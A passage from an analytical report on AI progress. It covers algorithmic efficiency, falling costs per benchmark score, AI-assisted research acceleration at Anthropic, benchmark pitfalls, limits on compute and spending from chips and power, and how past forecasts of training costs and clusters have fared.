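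*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from scale and how much from better methods. It fitted a scaling law, in which better methods act like extra compute, to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. But the paper attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and only 5–40% to new methods, because compute had grown faster than efficiency.

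In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test that efficiency gain, which the earlier estimates implied was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

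They found much of the missing gain by training models at several scales. Most innovations helped small and large models about equally, but the transformer, the network design behind current language models, improved faster with compute than the design it replaced. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−a with an old method and as C^−b with a new one, and the two perform equally at compute C₀. To match the new method at compute C, the old one would need more compute by a factor of

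(C/C₀)^(b/a − 1).

If b is 1.5 times a, the new method is 10 times as efficient at 100 times C₀ and 100 times as efficient at 10,000 times C₀. A developer that stayed at C₀ would see no benefit. When Gundlach and colleagues included such scale-dependent gains, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

In such cases there is no single answer to how much credit compute deserves, because the invention helps little without scale and also increases the gains from scale. The result also suggests that spending matters more than a simple split between compute and algorithms would imply, since some apparent algorithmic progress shows up only in large training runs. However, the evidence is mostly about one exceptional invention, and the analysis ends before reasoning models appeared.

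*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens et al., 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The comparison may overstate the effect of compute, because well-funded developers may also have better data and staff. Leading companies also no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

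### The falling price of a given score

A given level of capability soon becomes much cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this price falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

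The price of a given level of performance fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, by 7- to 10-fold. Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was first reached but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in prices. If computing per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, the remaining factor of about nine must come from smaller models, better methods and lower profit margins. One reader objected that investors keep prices artificially low by subsidising AI companies' losses, but the subsidy would have to keep growing to produce a steady decline, because a constant one would lower prices only once. Anthropic's operating loss was also small, at about 3% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

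These are prices for running a model, not for training one, and they apply to scores that some model has already reached. Developers can therefore spend more each year on setting new records while last year's performance becomes almost free. Another reader noted that practical work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and the cost of these may fall much more slowly.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

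Since late 2025, AI itself may have become an important cause of better methods. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

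The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

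In a rough check using Epoch AI's public scores, the best Anthropic model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to Fable 5.2 raises the ratio to 1.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

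METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

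In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. Each company sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research, and Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but it does not explain why METR thinks AI assistance is sustaining the pace now. The public scores cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict one lasting increase in Anthropic's rate of progress.

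If METR is right, AI must be speeding up research by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose a share m of earlier progress came from better methods and the rest came from growing compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve 1 + 1/m times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. That is 3 times as fast if m is one-half and 2.5 times if m is two-thirds.

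Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

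This kind of acceleration would let capabilities rise faster than budgets. But the AI systems doing the research and their experiments would both run on chips, so compute spending would still limit how much research a developer could do.

### Uneven progress

High index scores do not mean that models can do ordinary professional work reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two models have almost the same ECI score.

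Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Automatic scoring captures these weaknesses poorly.

Models are also less reliable than their peak performance suggests. Google researchers tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five attempts in a row right 86% of the time.

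Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. More computation at answering time therefore helps with some weaknesses more than others.

Neither test can show a plateau, because each covers models from only one period. But the results show that both tests still have room to measure progress.

### How benchmarks can mislead

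A saturated benchmark can make steady progress look like a plateau. Under the ECI formula, a rise in ECI score from 140 to 150 adds about 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI. A later rise from 160 to 170, an equal gain in capability, lifts the ARC-AGI score only from about 96% to 99%. Errors in the answer key can hide even that small improvement, because some correct answers are marked wrong.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to challenge models for years were saturated within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

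Replacing old benchmarks with new ones creates the opposite risk, of overstating progress. Scores on a new test start low, and developers can train models on similar tasks once the test becomes popular. If general ability stopped improving but developers kept preparing models for each new benchmark, every chart would still show rapid gains, and a combined index could count them as general progress.

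The ECI combines many tests, which reduces the effect of any single one but cannot remove a bias they share. Most benchmarks favour short, clearly specified tasks with answers that software can check, which are also the tasks best suited to RL. Epoch AI's staff assignments are harder to prepare for and cover messier work. Giving the same assignments to successive models would better test whether general ability is still rising.

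## Models of when spending and compute growth must slow

OpenAI's compute spending almost tripled in 2025, and the company planned to triple it again in 2026. No budget can grow that fast for long. Several researchers have tried to calculate when growth in spending, or in the supply of chips, has to slow. Most of their models concern how much compute developers can get, not how much capability each unit of compute adds.

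### Spending growth and cheaper chips

A developer's compute is its spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so their growth factors multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Spending must therefore grow about 3.1-fold a year (4/1.3) to keep compute growing fourfold. The table starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

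| Year | Spending needed if chips improve 30% a year | Spending needed if a dollar buys no more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 2027 | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| 2028 | $470 billion | $800 billion |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

The last column matters because scarcity can cancel the gains from better chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, enough to offset a typical year's improvement. Even in the cheaper case, one developer would spend more in 2029 than the whole sector's 2026 capex, which is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output.

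OpenAI forecasts spending about $750 billion in total by 2030, which implies slower growth than if compute quadrupled each year, when spending would total $670 billion by the end of 2028. If the forecast covers 2026 to 2030 and annual spending rises at a constant rate from $50 billion, that rate is about 57% a year. Compute would then roughly double each year.

The final training run can grow faster than the total budget for a while if the developer gives it a larger share. A run that used five gigawatts would be 25 times the size of Mythos, equivalent to about 2.3 years of fourfold annual growth, but it would leave little compute for research or customers while it ran. In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI similarly expected that reallocation could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

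### The 2022 calculation

Lohn and Musser (2022) made an early calculation of this kind in *AI and Compute*, using a much steeper trend. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018 that the compute behind the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and priced it at Google's cloud rates. A model on the trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021, $13 billion (the cost of the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, less than a year later.

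Lohn and Musser also compared the trend with the supply of chips, generously estimating that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. On that trend, a single model would have needed every data-centre chip in the world for three years by the end of 2025. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that date by only a year. An error of a factor k shifts such a date by ln k / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. For spending that grows 3.1-fold a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by about two years.

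Lohn and Musser expected the trend in training compute to break within two or three years and to "slow rather than end abruptly". It was probably breaking already, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly one-eightieth of the compute the trend implied. Growth in training compute settled at about fourfold a year, and models kept improving. Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last, but no one could infer from that how far compute could grow at a lower rate.

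### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether physical supply would allow fourfold growth to continue until 2030. It estimated the largest training run possible under each of four constraints, assuming a run lasts two to nine months and one company can obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
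| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1–5 gigawatts |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2–45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Batches that grow with the model |

Latency limits training speed because a network's layers must run one after another, and the chips must exchange results at each layer. Training also processes batches of data in sequence. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, further increases barely reduce it. A very large model could therefore take too long to train however many chips its developer owned.

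Given all four constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and about what fourfold annual growth would produce. It is also 5,000 times the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

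Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Its central estimate was that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts available for AI by 2030. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, with 70% of new capacity in the United States. At that pace, the United States would pass Epoch AI's 2030 estimate years early. Patel now considers chips the harder problem, because companies can build a data centre in less than a year but need two to three for a fab.

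The study left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the necessary cluster would cost. It suggested that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year might persuade investors. Anthropic's revenue from all its models reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so demand of about that size now exists. The potential market is much larger, since the world pays roughly $60 trillion a year for labour. If AI could do even a small part of that work, an investment of trillions could pay off.

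### Investors who wait for results

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because each expansion takes longer to build than the last. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, since a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather fund perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. A company can rent a few hundred chips within hours, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. Eventually the industry needs new fabs, which take longer still.

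Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI gives several reasons why delays could be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better benchmarks could show investors what a model is worth before it goes on sale. The added delay might be only four months for each tenfold increase.

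The expected slowdown did not appear in 2026 budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed money to further expansion well before they knew what the previous one would earn. This weakens the assumption that investors wait for the returns from one expansion before funding the next, but it does not shorten the time needed to build fabs.

### A slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects funding to become the limit near the end of the decade. The largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the computing hardware at OpenAI's Abilene site was due to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs keep growing about 2.35-fold a year, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. The 2028 system would cost more than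 six times as much as a leading-edge fab, so this model does not imply that funding will run out when spending reaches the cost of a fab.

The $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times GPT-4's training compute. If budgets then stopped growing, leaving only the 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance, the next 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

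or until about 2050. The previous one would have taken six years.

A commenter checked this from the supply side by multiplying the growth of computing per unit of chip area, the area of AI chips that fabs produce, and the share of those chips in one training system. For the late 2020s, the commenter estimated annual growth factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, which multiply to about 3.3. Part of that growth is temporary, because fabs can switch capacity from phone and computer chips to AI chips only once, and one company's share of AI chips cannot rise forever. Without those gains, the commenter expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year.

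Nesov accepted that rate as plausible if budgets keep rising by about 10% a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Nesov calculates that removing all avoidable profit margins on chips would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would bring the increase forward by less than three years.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

By outbidding other buyers, a single developer can expand its compute faster than the world's chip supply grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share rises by a third each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

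After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require sector capex to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Even doubling each year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

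High prices may slow the two developers before they run out of other companies' chips to rent. Patel estimates that they would need 70–80% of the new compute in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts. He thinks outbidding everyone else for that much would cost them $25–50 million a year per megawatt, compared with the usual $10–15 million. A developer's spending could then grow much faster than its compute.

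### What slower compute growth would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute growth to METR's time horizon. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

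growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage by which Y rises when training compute rises by 1%. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Better algorithms cannot make up the difference, because finding them takes compute too.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's internal spending projections as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows around 2028. On the old trend, models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029. With slower compute growth, they would reach it in 2033, and 80% reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

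The model rests on limited evidence. Its test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the results well, but the trend flattened slightly for the largest models. Allowing for that flattening increased the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Including human researchers made little difference, as halving compute growth still slowed progress by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

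*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicts a milder slowdown. Limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. Recent progress has also been faster than the Whitfill model assumes. The model uses the original doubling time of seven months, but the more recent figure is 3.5 months. If that pace lasts, models will reach month-long tasks before the projected slowdown can delay them much.

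### Can chip factories keep up?

Fabs are cheap relative to what AI companies spend on the chips made in them, even though their complexity makes them look like the obvious bottleneck. In 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast called this a "fab capex overhang". Nvidia's earnings from that year alone could have covered everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years.

Dwarkesh Patel bases his figure of $6 billion in fabs per gigawatt on Nvidia's Rubin systems. One gigawatt of them needs about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's N3 process, 6,000 from N5 and 170,000 of memory, and the equipment to make that many every year costs $3–4 billion, excluding buildings. Over five years, the fabs make one gigawatt of chips a year, and these run for five, four, three, two and one years, or 15 gigawatt-years in total. At an optimistic $100 billion per gigawatt-year, the chips would earn $1.5 trillion. Even if half of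 that goes to other costs, the return is more than 100 times the investment in fabs, so someone should be willing to pay for more of them.

High prices could lead other suppliers to expand production too. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity over five years for $100 billion. If data-centre owners paid twice that, the extra money would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capex at current rates. Generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so the owners could afford the higher price.

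Dylan Patel agrees that the incentive is enormous but thinks the supply chain will respond slowly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he argues that EUV lithography machines will be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. The wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre need about 2 million exposures. A machine can expose 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 exposures a year. Supplying one such data centre a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. Together they cost $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished data centre.

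ASML can make about 70 EUV machines a year now, and Patel expects a little over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers would then own about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. But each year's 80 to 100 new machines add capacity for only another 23 to 29 gigawatts of annual production. Chip output can therefore grow by a roughly fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

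Patel's forecasts follow this pattern. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029, so growth in yearly additions falls from 67% in 2027 to about 36% in 2029. The compute added each year will grow faster than the gigawatts added because chips are becoming more efficient. If computing per watt improves 1.28-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI used, added compute would grow about 1.7-fold in 2029. If each new chip generation is three to five times as efficient, as Patel more optimistically estimates, it would grow two- to threefold. Both rates are below the fourfold growth of recent years.

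Money cannot quickly remove the limit, because only a few specialists can make some of the parts. Each EUV machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. Thousands of other suppliers make parts, and many remember expanding for earlier booms that collapsed. Patel agrees that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, but every other supplier would need similar encouragement, and he doesn't expect that to happen within the next three years.

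Dwarkesh Patel suggested using older fabs instead. At equal numerical precision, a recent Nvidia chip does only about three times as much arithmetic as one made on a 7-nanometre process, so older fabs could add useful capacity. Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference, because large models run on many chips at once and newer systems move data between them much faster. In some uses, Nvidia's Blackwell systems are about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, even though both are made with similar processes. He still thinks chipmakers might turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough.

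His lithography estimate also leaves out improvements in the machines, so the ceiling is probably higher than he estimates. Even if it is not, a shortage of EUV machines would slow the growth of chip production without stopping it.

### If spending stops growing

When companies stop increasing their spending on chips, they still buy new ones every year. Suppose the compute they buy has been growing fourfold a year, and then spending freezes. Suppose also that each chip lasts five years and that each year's money buys 30% more compute than the last.

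| Years after spending freezes | Total compute, relative to the start | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 97% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 64% |
| 3 | 4.8 times | 50% |
| 4 | 6.8 times | 40% |
| 5 | 8.8 times | 30% |

If a developer that buys its chips freezes its yearly spending on them, its total compute still almost doubles in the first year because most of the old chips are still working. Growth then slows to the rate at which price-performance improves. A developer that rents its compute has no old chips to keep using, so if it freezes its yearly bill, its compute grows only as fast as rental prices fall.

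In the Whitfill model, progress would continue if long-run compute growth fell to 30% a year, but at about a fifth of its pace under fourfold annual growth. A time horizon that now doubles every 3.5 months would then double roughly every year and a half.

This depends on chips continuing to improve. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that chip companies pay for research from their sales, so flat spending on chips might stop them from improving. Nesov replied that designs already in development could keep price-performance rising into the 2030s. If improvement did stop, total compute would level off once companies were buying only enough chips to replace old ones. Capabilities could then rise only through better methods, developed with a fixed amount of compute.

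### Ways to avoid the slowdown

AI revenue could keep budgets growing. Dylan Patel cites a peak rate of $50 million a year in revenue per megawatt of compute serving customers. If 40% of Anthropic's compute earned that rate, the company would bring in $20 million a year per megawatt across all its compute. A megawatt normally costs $10–15 million a year, so before staff and other expenses, that revenue could pay for 1.3 to 2 times as much capacity the following year. Tripling capacity would require higher revenue per megawatt or outside money.

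Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of AI capex from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion coming from companies' own cash and $5 trillion from debt. Borrowing on that scale would probably raise interest rates. Meta has recently borrowed at 5–6%, and Patel thinks it would happily pay 8%, but higher rates would hurt banks, governments and companies with no stake in AI. He expects this harm, together with local restrictions on data centres, to slow construction even if AI remains very profitable.

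AI could also keep progress fast without faster growth in compute by doing more of the research itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed. Speed also rises with the ability of the AI doing the research, and by the end of the period research is ten times as fast for the same compute.

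Suppose research compute stayed frozen for that whole period. If the effect of AI's ability grows exponentially, as in the paper's scenario, the period would still last only

(1 − 0.1) / ln 10 ≈ 39%

as long as it would at the starting speed. But the tenfold gain is an assumption of the scenario, not a measurement.

The Whitfill model rules out this kind of acceleration by assuming that experimental compute, not labour, limits research. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic is evidence against the strictest version of that assumption, but Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time. A better test would be a year in which a leading developer's compute barely grew while the AI systems doing its research kept improving. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had such a year since 2023.

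## Forecasts and surveys, and how earlier predictions fared

Between 2022 and 2024, forecasters made many predictions about what frontier AI would cost by particular dates, and enough time has passed to check most of them. It is fairest to compare each prediction with the measure of spending the forecaster had in mind. An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave about that margin of error for his own estimates of costs at the time.

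### Dario Amodei's predictions

In a conversation published as *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei put the cost of the most expensive models of the day at about $100 million. He expected models to cost around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. In April 2024 he moved this timeline back slightly, saying that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion and that costs would reach $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*.

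Both predictions were for the cost of training one model, and they were much too high for final training runs. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in 2025. Pretraining Mythos cost at most $500 million, or perhaps $1 billion with RL. Amodei's range for 2025–2026 started at $5 billion. OpenAI or Google may have done larger runs privately.

Amodei may have been counting more than the final training run. Including experiments and failed attempts, Mythos would have cost at most $4 billion. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all its research and training compute in 2025, and the equipment for a cluster of Mythos's size costs $8–10 billion. His numbers therefore fit the cost of a cluster or a year of research much better than the cost of a training run.

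By November 2024 he was mixing the two measures. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, quotes him as saying that most frontier companies operated at a scale of roughly $1 billion and might go above $10 billion in 2026. He then said that they aimed to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. In March 2025 he returned to training costs, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that developers were "getting to" models that cost $10 billion to train.

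The prediction for 2026 was right for clusters. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that SpaceX's Memphis campus holds 670,000 AI chips, draws 1.29 gigawatts for computing and represents $48.7 billion of capital. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company's AI business is heading for nearly 1.44 million chips. If each costs as much as those in Memphis, all of them together will represent about $105 billion. That would be close to Amodei's figure for 2027, but SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other developers.

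Amodei stood to benefit from forecasting high costs. Anthropic was raising billions of dollars, some of it from Google and Amazon, which also sell compute. If investors believe the next model will cost $10 billion, a very large funding round looks necessary, and potential competitors may not try to build one.

He was more cautious about Anthropic's own orders. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he would not buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, even though tenfold annual revenue growth could in theory pay for it. He explained that Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue came to "only" $800 billion. A developer has to order data centres one or two years before it knows its revenue, so it may buy much less compute than it thinks would be useful.

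### Trend lines for training runs

Cottier and colleagues' forecast of billion-dollar runs by 2027, which refers to the amortised cost of a final run, is on course. If pretraining costs grow from Mythos's level by their factor of 2.4 for one more year, they will reach $0.8–1.2 billion. The same growth rate also explains Amodei's error. At that rate, a $100 million model in 2023 implies a $576 million model in 2025, which is not far from the estimate for Grok 4. Amodei's top figure required costs to grow tenfold each year.

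*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) gives a steeper projection, in which the hardware cost of training the most expensive model reaches $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, called this "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and not a considered forecast. Meyer does not specify whether the figure covers a whole cluster or only one run's share of it, but the growth rate implies that it is one run's share. Sevilla said costs were roughly tripling each year. If GPT-4's run cost $40 million in early 2023, tripling brings the cost to about $120 billion by mid-2030. Starting from the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware would give $2.4 trillion.

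The projection therefore concerns final runs. Extrapolated back from $140 billion in mid-2030, it implies a run costing about $1.7 billion in mid-2026, roughly two to five times the estimates for Mythos. By those estimates, actual spending is between six months and a year and a half behind the projection.

Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost in 2030. At Cottier and colleagues' central rate, GPT-4's $40 million training cost grows to $24 billion by mid-2030. At the ends of their 95% interval, 2.0 and 3.1 times a year, it grows to $6 billion and $155 billion. The same historical data are therefore compatible with a 2030 training run that costs anywhere from less than a third of today's price for a fab to seven times that price.

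### Aschenbrenner's clusters

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness, with separate forecasts for the largest training cluster and for the world's total AI investment.

| Year | Largest training cluster | Its power | Total AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
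| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

The Memphis campus matches the cluster Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 in both cost and power. His investment figure for 2026 was too low by about half, since Dylan Patel puts sector capex that year at a little over $1 trillion, a level Aschenbrenner expected it to pass in 2027. Patel expects more than $2 trillion in 2028, in line with the table. Aschenbrenner's numbers, which many readers thought absurd in 2024, have held up better than Amodei's more modest-sounding ones.

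Aschenbrenner assumed that developers would train models on clusters of this size, but Mythos's pretraining used at most 200 megawatts, a level his trend line reached in the second half of 2024. He also thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody can check yet. He has since founded a hedge fund that invests in AI, so he now profits if investors share his expectations.

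The results for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, show the same gap between clusters and training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts and found that compute had grown mostly on pace. Their best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Across all their quantitative measures, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

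### Predictions of an early plateau

Sceptics have also made predictions specific enough to check. In March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that capabilities were about to level off, he was wrong, because the best ECI score has risen by about 48 points since GPT-4. His complaint that neural networks are unreliable has held up better, as the repeated-question results from *Humanity's First Exam* show.

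In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They later moved the likely date to 2028. The largest disclosed datasets are still only about a tenth of the effective stock in their later estimate.

In late 2024, DCD suggested that the disappointing results at OpenAI and Google might affect plans for ever larger clusters. Clusters kept growing, so Amodei was more accurate about them than the sceptics of that period. But if Lifland and Kokotajlo are right about GPT-4.5, the largest training runs stopped growing for about a year, which would make the sceptics more accurate about final runs.

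Amodei still disagreed with them in February 2026, when he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that pretraining continued to bring gains and that RL scaled in a similar way. The episode's title, "We are near the end of the exponential", refers to his view that AI was only a few years from matching "a country of geniuses in a data center", not to a plateau.

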